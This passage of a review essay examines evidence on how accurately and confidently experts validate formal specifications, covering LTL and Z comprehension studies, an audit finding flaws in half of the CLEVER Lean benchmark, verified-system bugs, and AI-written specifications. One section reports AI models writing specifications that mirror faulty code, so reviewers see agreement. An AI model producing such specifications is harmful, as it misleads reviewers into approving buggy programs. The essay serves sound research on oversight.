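The regression is the weaker evidence because its 1,860 answers came from only 62 people, and answers from one person are not independent. A good validator tends to be right repeatedly. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) explain in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* that a study comparing groups of people should base its sample size on the number of people, not the number of observations. The regression that Siu and colleagues describe has no term for the individual participant. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model,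 which accounts for some people doing better than others on every question. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) use one in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* to account for differences between participants and between questions.

Based on the published averages, the variance of the scores would have been about 30 × 0.45 × 0.55, or 7.4, if all the answers had been independent. The actual variance was 6.1², or 37.2, five times as large. A regression that treats the answers as independent will therefore understate the standard error for any personal characteristic by a factor of up to about √5, or 2.2. Education, for example, was significant in the regression (p = 0.014) but not in a simple correlation that used one score per person (p = 0.079).

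The correlation for familiarity counts each person once, so it avoids this problem. The paper reports its p-value as 0.019, slightly lower than the value of about 0.028 expected for a correlation of 0.279 with 62 people. A p-value of 0.028 would narrowly miss the 0.025 threshold required by a correction for two correlations, so the evidence is moderate.

Siu and colleagues plot the individual scores but give no average for the experts, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. If the whole correlation came from a gap between the 13 experts and the 49 other participants, the experts would have scored roughly 56% and the others roughly 42%, a difference of about four answers in 30. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.49, so by the same conversion the gap could be less than one answer or as many as seven. These figures are compatible with the MIT News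 report that the experts did only slightly better, but also with a useful advantage.

Familiarity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how participants ranked, since the squared correlation is 0.08. Scores also varied considerably among the experts. Someone choosing a validator would learn something from a candidate's background in formal methods, but probably more from a short test.

The experiment also can't show that training caused the advantage. Nobody assigned participants to study formal methods, and people who choose to study them probably differ from the general public in other relevant ways, such as mathematical ability or a taste for puzzles.

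### Confidence in right and wrong answers

The researchers compared each participant's average confidence in their correct answers with their average confidence in their wrong ones, so each person counted once. Across all 62 participants, confidence was slightly higher for correct answers (p = 0.005, d = 0.09), a difference that Siu and colleagues call detectable but "operationally negligible". The result was similar among the 49 participants who were less familiar with formal methods (p = 0.002, d = 0.123). The 13 experts were highly confident throughout, with no significant difference between correct and wrong answers.

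Nobody's confidence was much help in finding mistakes. This may be because of how people search. Someone who answers "valid" after finding one winning plan has the same experience whether the specification is valid or also permits a loss, so they have no reason to be less sure when they are wrong.

The experts' high confidence when they were wrong fits the feeling-of-expertise account in the previous section better than the idea that knowledge exposes errors. But Siu and colleagues plot the experts' higher confidence without reporting a test of the difference between the groups. The cases were also drawn at random, so the experts' wrong answers were probably on harder cases than the novices'.

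Self-rating also complicates the comparison. The researchers grouped people by their self-rated knowledge on one five-point scale, then compared their self-rated confidence on another. Anyone who tends to choose high numbers would appear both expert and confident. Atir and colleagues also found that people's opinion of their own knowledge affects what they claim to know, so grouping people by that opinion may partly select for confidence. Lowering the unsupported ratings would have removed the clearest cases, but not real experts who overrate their expertise.

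Some of the experts' extra confidence may also have been justified, because they were probably more accurate. A five-point scale can't show whether their extra confidence exceeded their extra accuracy. Still, if their accuracy was anywhere near 56%, being "very confident" in the ordinary sense is hard to defend. They seem to have been overconfident in this task, though nobody can say by how much.

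### Whether experts' confidence is less informative

The results do not establish the stronger claim that experts' confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones less well than novices' confidence does. Siu and colleagues found a significant difference among the novices and none among the experts, but they tested each group separately and did not test whether the groups differed from each other. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) describes inferring a group difference from such results as a common error in applied research, because the gap between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. Of 200 articles examined in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, 111 made this error when they claimed that an effect differed between males and females.

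A non-significant result among 13 people may only mean that the sample was too small. Estimating how likely this is requires the effect size for paired data, d_z, which is the average difference within each person divided by the standard deviation of those differences. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* explains that d_z equals t/√n. With 49 people, a p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a t of about 3.27, so d_z is 3.27/7, or 0.47. The published d of 0.123 is the wrong figure to use here, because it is not d_z. A d_z of 0.123 would have given a p-value of about 0.39.

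The published figure presumably divides by the spread of confidence between people instead, an alternative that *Is "sky" bluer than "grass" is green?* describes. If so, the two figures together show that the novices differed widely in their general confidence, and that each person's confidence changed only slightly between right and wrong answers. Still, a d_z of 0.47 implies that about two-thirds of them were more confident, on average, when they were right.

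Now suppose that experts' confidence is exactly as informative as novices', with a d_z of 0.47 in both groups. A test on 49 people would find the difference about 89% of the time, and a test on 13 people only about 34% of the time. The probability of a significant result among the novices and a non-significant one among the experts is then

P₁(1 − P₂) = 0.89 × 0.66 ≈ 0.59,

where P₁ and P₂ are the chances of detecting the difference in each group. An experiment of this size would therefore produce the published pattern more often than not, even if the groups did not differ at all.

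The formula comes from Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups*, who studied the same error in medical trials. They simulated 10,000 trials of two treatments with identical effects and 30 patients in each group. In 37% of the trials, one group showed a significant change and the other did not. The problem is worse when the groups differ greatly in size, as they did in the formal methods experiment.

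The experts' non-significant result slightly supports the stronger claim that their confidence carried no information. The test would be non-significant 95% of the time if that claim were true, and 66% of the time if the experts were like the novices. The result therefore favors the claim by only about 1.4 to 1.

Directly comparing the two groups would have been the right test, but it would not have settled the matter either. Even if the experts' confidence was completely uninformative, a comparison of 13 people with 49 would have detected the difference from the novices only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 73 people in each group, assuming that the differences vary as much among experts as among novices. Few experiments on formal methods could recruit that many experts.

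In another study, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts and junior researchers judged social science research and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence was significantly correlated with being correct among the juniors (0.095, from 2,530 ratings) but not among the experts (0.056, from 384 ratings). Both correlations were tiny, and the difference between them was well within the range of chance. The experts' correlation would also have been significant with as many ratings as the juniors gave, and the paper attributes the juniors' significant result to their larger number of ratings.

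The confidence scale may also have hidden a difference. If the experts in the robot game chose 4 or 5 for nearly every answer, they had little room to rate their correct answers higher than their wrong ones. An expert who felt 95% sure of one answer and 80% sure of another might have marked both "very confident", whereas a percentage scale could have shown the difference.

### Later accounts of the result

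According to MIT News, the experts were much more confident than the novices, "regardless of whether they were correct". That reasonably describes these 13 people, although "regardless" rests on the weak test. Siu and colleagues are more careful, writing only that their data are consistent with experts being equally confident whether right or wrong. In their conclusion, they go further and suggest that the formal methods community as a whole, like the experts in the experiment, overestimates how interpretable specifications are. But the experiment measured people's confidence in their own answers, not their beliefs about how well others can read a formula. The survey of 25 papers is better evidence for this broader criticism because it documents claims that nobody had checked.

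Suh and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that experts can be "vastly overconfident" about how well they understand explainable AI methods they helped to design. The experts in the experiment judged specifications that the researchers gave them, not methods they had helped to design, and none of the experts came from the researchers' own groups. People might well be more overconfident about their own work, or they might understand it better, but this experiment can't show which.

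In this experiment, people who knew formal methods were probably more accurate and were very confident, but neither group's confidence ratings would have helped anyone find the errors. The results don't show that expertise breaks the link between confidence and accuracy, because the novices' confidence was barely connected to their accuracy in the first place. Even if the experts' confidence carried no information at all, they would have lost only a difference that Siu and colleagues consider too small to matter in practice.

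How far this applies to experts at work depends on what they normally do. Formal methods researchers mostly use specifications to have software prove things about a system, and they seldom search a specification by hand for a permitted plan that fails. Siu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat all their participants as new to the task. They suggest that experience in breaking rules may be more useful than experience in constructing them, so auditors or quality assurance staff might have done better. This fits Kahneman and Klein's observation that people can be expert in one part of a job but not another. The experiment also leaves open how well experts would do with practice. In the 2024 follow-up, which added exercises for some participants, Hurley and colleagues report an average accuracy of 65%.

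Reviewers of real systems also have information that the participants lacked. A reviewer who has seen dozens of specifications from the same team has some idea how often they are wrong, and can be more suspicious if the rate is high. In the experiment, participants missed out on about 67 cents whether they approved a specification that let the robot lose or rejected a good one. A real reviewer who approves a dangerous system may lose their job or cause an accident, while rejecting a sound design usually causes only a delay. These higher stakes might make experts search harder for a losing plan, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they would find it.

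## Experiments on how trained people read and write formal logic

Only 13 people in the robot-game experiment knew formal methods well. Other researchers have tested larger groups of people who all had some training in formal logic. Their experiments provide the best evidence that experience makes people more accurate, but very little evidence about confidence, because few of the researchers measured it.

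### Drawing one inference from a rule

Z is a specification language that uses sets and ordinary logic to describe how each operation of a program changes its data. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1998), in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, asked whether Z users make the same mistakes in formal logic that psychologists had found people make when reasoning in everyday language. Over two years, 120 people took part in four experiments. Most were academic staff, and the rest were students and software professionals. They had used Z for 4.6 years on average, and 110 had studied formal logic.

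One task describes an operation that follows this rule, where ⇒ means "if ... then" and colour′ is the color after the operation:

(shape = circle) ⇒ (colour′ ≠ blue)

Participants learn that the color afterwards is not blue, and have to choose what follows about the shape. The correct answer is that nothing follows, because the rule covers only circles and a square might also end up some color other than blue. Concluding that the shape is a circle is a tempting mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent. A realistic version of the task concerns a nuclear reactor, with a rule that the status is not "Ok" if the cooler temperature exceeds its maximum. If the status is not "Ok", the temperature may be too high, or the reactor may have some other fault.

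Forty people took the experiment on if-then rules. The half given abstract material answered 79% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the half given realistic material. In the other experiments, though, the abstract group did better on many tasks.

Almost everyone (98%) could apply a rule forwards, from "circle" to "not blue". The success rate for avoiding the fallacy above, affirming the consequent, was probably 73%. The paper lists 85% for it and 73% for denying the antecedent (concluding from "not a circle" that the color is blue), but these figures seem to be swapped, because affirming the consequent is the harder of the two in both the paper's discussion and its statistical model.

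Accuracy correlated with years of using Z (0.41) and with self-rated expertise (0.45). With 40 people, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation is about 0.16 to 0.67, so the advantage of expertise is probably real but could be small or large.

Vinter and colleagues also built a model that predicts the chance of a correct answer from a person's expertise, the type of inference and the material. For affirming the consequent, their formula gives these chances:

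| Self-rated expertise | Realistic material | Abstract material |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 65% | 43% |
| Proficient | 91% | 81% |
| Expert | 92% | 82% |

Almost all the benefit comes between "novice" and "proficient", and the model shows no measurable difference between "proficient" and "expert". Like the regression in the robot-game experiment, the model treats hundreds of answers from only 40 people as independent, so the gap between novices and the rest is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, although the correlations are consistent with it.

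According to the same model, a formula's phrasing can matter about as much as the reader's expertise. Suppose a missile specification contains the rule "if the current position is not the target, report a miss". A reader who learns that the report was a hit has to reason backwards to conclude that the missile is on target. Under the model, a novice has a 79% chance of doing so and an expert has a 96% chance. With the equivalent rule "if the report is a hit, the current position is the target", the chances rise to 97% and over 99%. Nobody tested these particular predictions, but they suggest that part of expertise is the ability to cope with awkward formulas.

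### How far a short course takes people

Vinter and colleagues concluded that even experienced software engineers make many errors when reasoning about formal specifications. In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 university students who had studied Z for about two months. The students answered 89% of questions about mathematical symbols correctly and 79% of questions about if-then rules, but their accuracy fell to 66% when one rule contained another. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer argue that modest training is enough to understand specifications, and that the earlier findings "do not necessarily hold".

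The two studies differ less in their results than in their conclusions. The students' 79% on if-then rules is no better than what Vinter and colleagues found, so much of the dispute is about whether one wrong answer in five is a lot. Siu and colleagues also point out that all the students were taking a course on formal specification at the time, and that they scored best on recognizing symbols.

The students had the most trouble with incomplete operations, where they answered 63% of the questions correctly. If a Z operation can change a variable but its description doesn't mention that variable, the variable may take any value, whereas in an ordinary program it would keep its old one. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer suspect that the students read the specifications as if they were programs. Someone who reads a deposit operation this way will assume that the account holder's name stays the same,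 even though the specification allows it to change.

This mistake matters especially for validation because it makes a specification look stricter than it is. Novices also write formulas that are too permissive, more often in richer logics. In *Right or Wrong* (2024), a study of novices writing software models, about 7% of submissions in the simpler logics had this error, compared with about 15% in first-order logic (which adds "for all" and "there exists") and LTL.

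### Students and researchers using temporal logic

Greenman and colleagues began studying LTL after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic. The audience had some knowledge of LTL, but nobody pointed out the mistake. The team then tested students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods.

The questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights. For some, people saw a formula and a trace and judged whether the trace satisfied the formula. For others, they translated a formula into English, or an English sentence into a formula. A later group of 11 students answered similar questions about a toy locomotive while explaining their reasoning aloud.

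| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 later students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a trace to a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translating LTL into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translating English into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The figures are error rates. Those for matching traces count only the errors that Greenman and colleagues linked to a misconception.

The researchers did better on every task, but the evidence is stronger for writing formulas than for reading them. If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the researchers' advantage would be about 6 to 32 percentage points in writing and about −1 to 17 in reading. Since each person answered several questions, the true intervals are wider.

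The researchers also had clearer questions than the 57 students, because the team reworded some questions after those students gave 18 answers that were correct under a reasonable but unintended reading of the English. Those answers can explain at most about six percentage points of the students' 47% error rate in writing formal logic. The 11 later students gave no such answers, and their error rate was also 47%.

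Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the trace-matching data and found that people had more trouble recognizing traces that violated a formula than traces that satisfied it. This resembles the bias toward approval in their own experiment. But the cause here may be misunderstanding of the logic rather than a general tendency to say "yes", because the most common misconceptions in these data lead people to accept traces they should reject. Of the 64 errors that the 57 students made in matching traces, 29 came from a single misunderstanding of "until".

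### What "until" requires

*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a training presentation for LTL, uses the rule "not(cookie) until homework-done". The correct reading is that the child finishes the homework at some point and has no cookie before then. The rule does not restrict what happens afterwards.

People make two different mistakes with such rules. Under a weak reading, the homework doesn't have to happen, and the rule only bans cookies for as long as it remains undone. Under an exclusive reading, the ban must end when the homework is done, so the child must have a cookie at that moment. The three readings disagree about particular traces:

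| What the child does | Correct reading | Weak reading | Exclusive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never does homework, never has a cookie | Violates | Satisfies | Violates |
| Does homework, never has a cookie | Satisfies | Satisfies | Violates |
| Has a cookie as soon as the homework is done | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |

The exclusive reading is more dangerous for a person approving a specification. Someone who reads "sound the alarm until a guard arrives" this way will think the rule guarantees that the alarm stops, but it permits the alarm to sound forever. The weak reading makes a rule look looser than it is. Someone who writes "stay out of the room until someone gives clearance" with this reading in mind will be surprised when a planner reports that no plan can satisfy the rule because clearance never comes.

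In the translations from LTL into English, Greenman and colleagues found 26 cases of the weak reading of "until" among the 57 students and two among the researchers. For the exclusive reading, the counts were 15 and one. The researchers each saw only three of the five formulas, so the counts exaggerate the difference, but they clearly understood "until" better.

The researchers had no such advantage with the formula Red ⇒ X(X(X(Red))), which means that if the red light is on in the first state, it is on again three states later. Many people read it as a rule for every state, although it has no "always" in front. Four researchers made this mistake. Each formula would have been shown to about 17 of the 29 researchers, so roughly a quarter of those who saw this one misread it, compared with eight of the 57 students. The numbers are too small to show that researchers are worse at this, but perhaps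 people used to seeing "always" at the start of a rule add it without noticing. A reviewer who does this will approve a rule that applies only to the first state.

### Experts outside their usual logic

The advantage of expertise disappeared in a later study of a slightly different logic. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues studied a version of LTL in which traces end rather than run forever. The operators look the same, but some facts about them change. In ordinary LTL, "always eventually a" differs from "eventually always a". If a means that a light is on, a light that blinks forever satisfies the first and violates the second. When the trace ends, both formulas mean only that a is true in the last state, so they are equivalent.

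The team gave the test to 24 people at or connected with a 2023 research symposium on this logic, many of them leading researchers, and to two classes of students who had recently had lectures on the logic. Of the formulas the symposium group wrote, 34% were wrong, compared with 21% and 25% for the two classes. The symposium group also made more errors than either class in describing formulas, matching traces and checking equations.

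This doesn't show that the students knew more logic. The students did the test as homework, while the researchers had 15 minutes during a conference, although many finished later. The groups also received different numbers of questions, so the paper warns against comparing their percentages directly. Only 11 of the researchers said they knew the finite version well. But organizations often use experts under similar conditions, asking a busy person with a strong reputation in a field to review something close to their specialty without a recent refresher.

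### Why skill at one task may not carry over

Matching a trace, drawing an inference and validating a specification can involve the same formula and still require different skills. One of the LTL questions asked people to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state". A common wrong answer was

F(Red ∧ X(G(not Red))),

which means that at some point the red light is on, and from the next state onward it stays off.

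A reader can check whether a trace satisfies this formula by going through its states in order. If the red light is on, off, on, and then off forever, the trace satisfies the formula because the light is on in the third state and off ever after. The reader can also see, in one step of reasoning, that the formula implies that the red light eventually stays off. Neither task requires the reader to know what the author wanted.

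A validator has to decide whether the red light is on exactly once in every trace that satisfies the formula. The trace above is a counterexample, but the validator has to come up with it unaided. Validation therefore requires searching for counterexamples as well as checking whether a given trace satisfies the formula.

The search in this example should be easy. Each trace in these tests has four states followed by a fifth that repeats forever, so there are 32 possible traces for a single light. The formula allows 15 of them, and in 11 of those the red light comes on more than once. Someone who picked an allowed trace at random would therefore find the mistake nearly three times out of four. But people probably start with the trace they had in mind when they wrote the formula, and may not look at any others.

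Experts make this mistake too. In the 2022 study, researchers wrote four formulas that were wrong in this way. In the later study, the "exactly once" formula accounted for 24 wrong answers from 14 people, and eight of these answers came from the symposium group. The researchers in the 2022 study made errors about 3% of the time when matching traces and 28% of the time when writing formulas. Writing a formula isn't the same as validating one, but researchers who had successfully validated their formulas would have corrected them before submitting.

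The Z research also treated these skills as separate. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996), in *Reasoning about formal software specifications*, divided work with specifications into reading, writing, understanding, translating and reasoning. Siu and colleagues, summarizing the Z studies, report that short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. An expert's record in proving theorems or finding faults in individual traces is therefore weak evidence of how well they validate. The correlations with experience in Z came from tasks with a handful of premises and four possible conclusions, and these tasks also left out the search.

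### What the experiments reveal about confidence

The published results of the Z experiments include no confidence ratings. Greenman and colleagues asked the 57 students how confident they were, because this took less time than having them explain each translation, but did not report any analysis of the ratings. They have published their data, so other researchers may be able to analyze the ratings. It would be useful to know whether students who misread "until" were as confident as those who read it correctly.

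When trained people make errors, there is some reason to expect them to feel sure of their answers. Greenman and colleagues distinguish misconceptions, which are wrong ideas about the logic, from other mistakes, such as slips of the hand. People who slip may sense that something went wrong, but people with a misconception apply their wrong rule correctly, so everything they check confirms the answer. If training removes slips faster than misconceptions, experts will make fewer errors but feel sure about a larger share of them. Their accuracy would rise, but their confidence would become less useful for finding mistakes. No experiment on formal logic has tested this, though people who got "exactly once" wrong in the later study tended to make the same mistake in both versions of the logic, as they would if they had a misconception.

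Training in logic seems to raise confidence. *LogicLearner* (2025) describes a tool for practicing proofs in a discrete mathematics course at Columbia University. After the lessons and practice, students were far more confident that they could write a complete and correct proof. Average exam performance on proof questions rose by roughly 5% once the tool became available. These results don't show that confidence outran ability, because the confidence ratings reflect everything students learned in the unit, while the exam results compare students who had the tool with earlier students who took the same course without it.

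Experts often gain confidence from agreeing with each other, but the Z experiments give a reason for caution. In a pilot study, every participant made the same error in translating one simple formula into English. Vinter and colleagues warn that reviewers who work together may overlook such errors because they all share them. Suppose three reviewers each have a 27% chance of falling for a fallacy. All three will be wrong only about 2% of the time if their errors are independent, but if the formula misleads them all in the same way, they could all be wrong up to 27% of the time, and agreeing would make them more certain.

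In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it kept their answer after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

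Some of the mathematicians may have missed the problem at first and then been reluctant to change their minds. But the researchers interpret the disagreement as a difference in standards for what a proof may leave out. If so, both sides could be right by their own standards, and nobody could judge how well calibrated their confidence was without first choosing a standard. People who validate AI behavior can face the same difficulty when they agree about what a system will do but disagree about whether it is acceptable.

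## Audits of specifications that experts had written or approved

The experiments so far used formulas that nobody planned to rely on, and most participants worked alone. People who write specifications for actual projects usually have more time and have colleagues who check their work. Audits of finished specifications give some idea of how many errors still get through.

### Errors in half of a benchmark

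*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 161 small programming tasks for testing whether AI models can write programs and prove them correct. The tasks use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Annotators wrote a reference specification for each task by hand, which took 25 minutes on average, and spent another 15 minutes per task reviewing each other's work. Several members of the team had already built a proof-writing agent and a set of competition problems for Lean, so they knew the language well.

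Thakur and colleagues were also trying to avoid a fault in an earlier benchmark, where an AI-written specification accepted a program that always returned 0 as the solution to a complicated problem about winning votes. They wrote that their own human-curated specifications "ensure completeness and robustness".

A year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, reported arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. They gave an AI agent each task's English description and had it write its own specification, then try to prove it equivalent to the reference. If the two were not equivalent, the agent had to say whether its own specification was wrong, the reference was wrong, or the English allowed both readings. They asked it to support any claim of error with an argument or a counterexample.

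The figure of 80 comes from three runs of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, and a task counted if any one run flagged it. This rule is lenient, but the flags were fairly consistent. The agent flagged 73 of the 81 flawed tasks (the 80, plus one with a faulty helper function) in at least two runs. Agents based on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which did not contribute to the count, flagged 77 of the same 81 tasks between them, and only 8 of the 80 tasks not counted as flawed.

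Sosso and colleagues then sent every finding to CLEVER's authors, who accepted all of them and are correcting the benchmark. It is reasonable to treat all 80 as real defects, because these authors had strong reason to defend their work and could test the counterexamples themselves. Their agreement is still a limited check, since accepting a finding is easier than making one and they rejected none. Some of the defects matter much more than others. One reference describes decrypting a message when the task is to encrypt it, while another fails only when someone asks for a number in base 0.

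### Four correct conditions and a missing one

Problem 72 asks for a program that takes a list of numbers and a limit. It should answer "true" if the list reads the same backwards and its sum is within the limit, and "false" otherwise. In English, the reference specification has four conditions:

- If the answer is true, the list reads the same backwards.
- If the answer is true, the sum is within the limit.
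- If the list does not read the same backwards, the answer is false.
- If the sum is over the limit, the answer is false.

A program that always answers "false" satisfies all four conditions for every list, because nothing in the specification ever requires the answer "true". Two of the conditions apply only when the answer is true, and the other two apply only when the list is asymmetrical or the sum too large. Yet the program is wrong for the list 3, 2, 3 with a limit of 10, since that list is symmetrical and adds up to 8.

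A reviewer who checks the conditions one at a time will find each correct. The last two only restate the first two in reverse, but they make the specification look thorough. To catch the error, the reviewer has to notice that a fifth condition is missing, or think of a useless program and check it against the specification.

Thakur and colleagues printed this specification in their paper as an example of good practice, next to a one-line version that they considered worse because an AI model could copy the program from it. The one-line version, which makes the answer true if and only if both requirements hold, is correct. Problem 72 is also one of only four tasks for which the benchmark supplies a complete proof that a program meets the specification. The proof did not reveal the flaw, because a correct program also satisfies a specification that is too permissive.

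Other defects come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on its natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 5 equals 0. In a task about counting the digit 7, this allows a running tally to drop from 5 to 2, because the difference is 0, the same as for no change. Pitfalls of this kind affected 48 of the 80 references, and 21 contained misinterpretations of the task.

The most common mistake, found in 15 references, was confusing "P and Q" with "if P then Q". For example, one reference should have specified what the program must do if its input is alphabetic, but it required the input to be alphabetic, which no program can ensure. Because the mistake recurred so often, the annotators may well have shared the habit behind it, in which case reviewing each other's work would have helped little. Vinter and colleagues warned of this danger after all their pilot participants mistranslated the same formula.

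### Which errors a proof exposes

The audit also tests the feedback account, which predicts that engineers will learn from proof tools when a specification is too strict but not when it is too permissive. The Claude agent tried to write a program for each reference specification and prove that the program satisfied it. It succeeded on 34 of the 81 flawed tasks, so someone who looked only at the proofs would have seen nothing wrong with those tasks.

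Permissive errors were the most likely to escape detection. Sosso and colleagues identified 17 flawed tasks whose types of error usually weaken a specification. The agent completed a proof for 13 of these (76%), but for only 21 of the other 64 flawed tasks (33%). They inferred each error's effect from its type instead of checking case by case, and they call the analysis exploratory, but the difference is large and in the direction the feedback account predicts.

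### Bugs in verified distributed systems

In an earlier audit of much larger programs, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems in which several servers cooperate to process requests or store data. Each system had a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing the systems.

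| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | A check that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool that reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server that crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The two sets of systems differ too much for a strict comparison, but the proofs seem to have protected the parts they covered.

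The check that could never fail was in a photo-sharing example. One user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". If another user's program reads that word, it should check that the photo has arrived too. Instead it checked that the post was not empty, which had to be true once the program had read "Uploaded".

The other specification bug is disputed. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. An application that counts requests could then count the same one twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification did not cover duplicates and that, as they understood it, the guarantee they were proving did not include this protection. Fonseca and colleagues thought most application developers would expect the protection, but admitted that its absence had not been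 obvious to them at first.

The 11 bugs in the connecting code also involve a kind of validation, because a proof holds only if its assumptions about the system's surroundings are true. One proof assumed a reliable network, but the system's servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A reviewer who understood the main specification perfectly could still have missed this mismatch.

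Two specification bugs in three systems are less reassuring than they may seem after 80 in 161 tasks, because each of these systems has only a few top-level specifications, and their developers had worked with them while building tens of thousands of lines of code. Errors in a specification are also harder to find by testing, because they don't make a server crash. Fonseca and colleagues observe that a specification is often much shorter than the program, which makes developers more confident that they can check it by reading. Problem 72 shows that checking by reading can fail even on four short lines.

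### Specifications written by AI

AI models can now write specifications for people to approve. In the Lean audit, the best agent wrote a specification that it judged valid, meaning a defensible reading of the English, for 98.8% of the tasks over its three runs. Sosso and colleagues inspected that agent's work for evident errors, but the CLEVER team confirmed only the verdicts on the benchmark, not the validity of the new specifications.

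In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much worse results. They gave three AI models the English requirements for programming-contest problems and 903 incorrect human-written programs, without telling the models about the mistakes. Verification against a faithful specification should fail, because the programs don't meet the requirements. Each model produced a usable specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs.

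Much of this gap comes from the setup. The models wrote C specifications in a single attempt with reasoning turned off, and often made syntax errors. The researchers also couldn't classify 303 of the specifications from GPT-5.5, the strongest model. If all of these were faithful, the model's success rate would rise from 26% to about 60%.

The more dangerous result is a specification that a faulty program satisfies. The researchers classified 33 of GPT-5.5's specifications this way. In 27 of them, the model had described what the faulty code did instead of what it was required to do, and the other six were too weak to expose the bug. A reviewer who compares such a specification with the code will find that they agree.

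Wang and colleagues classified the specifications automatically by checking whether each one accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. They compared these labels with human analysis of 150 specifications and found moderate agreement, with Cohen's kappa between 0.51 and 0.57 for the three models. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa rose to between 0.67 and 0.72 when they left out cases that could not be classified.

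These figures compare people with software, so they don't show how often two people would agree. They may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 150 cases to tune the method. The sample doesn't look random either. The software classified 19 of the sample's 50 GPT-5.5 specifications as copying the faulty code, compared with 27 of the 727 usable ones in the full study. Agreement on the full set could be quite different.

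Some researchers try to detect weak specifications automatically. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes small changes to a program and counts how many of the altered versions a specification rejects. A trivial specification rejects few of them. Fonseca and colleagues similarly disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicates. But if the original program is wrong, a specification can reject every altered version and still describe the wrong behavior.

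### What the audits leave out about reviewers

None of these audits measures calibration, because nobody recorded how sure the reviewers were of each specification. Thakur and colleagues' claim of completeness comes closest to a statement of confidence. But the claim is about the benchmark as a whole, and people presenting a new dataset have reasons to sound confident, so it would be unfair to read it as 100% confidence in every reference, which would mean overconfidence of 50 percentage points. The annotators may have had doubts about particular tasks. If they had rated their confidence in each reference as they finished it, the audit could have shown whether they were less sure of the 80 flawed ones.

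The audits also lack a comparison with novices, who might have made many more errors, and a count of the errors that reviewers caught before release. CLEVER's annotators could have caught one flawed reference in five during review (20 of 100) or four in five (320 of 400), and 80 errors would remain in either case.

The rate of one in two is probably not typical. In preliminary work, Sosso and colleagues found errors in 17 of 49 CLEVER tasks but in only 6 of 189 tasks from VERINA, a similar benchmark, and they went on to audit CLEVER in full. These counts include faulty programs as well as faulty specifications. CLEVER was an attractive choice because its scoring depends heavily on the references. *VERINA* (2025) had already noted that this scoring assumes a sound and complete reference.

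### The Riemann hypothesis as a contrasting case

Validation can be much more secure than this. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Specialists certified it as correct the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

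They could do this because almost all the work was verification. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed four questions for such proofs eight days earlier. Software can help answer three of them: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that two independently written checkers accepted the full proof. Using several checkers guards against faults in any one, a concern after the spike in bugs in Lean's checkers that Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche*.

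The remaining question is whether the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, and people had little to read to check this. The hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of one half. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. They had also developed the theory of these functions in Lean and used it to prove a classic theorem about prime numbers. That work would probably have exposed any serious mistake in the definitions.

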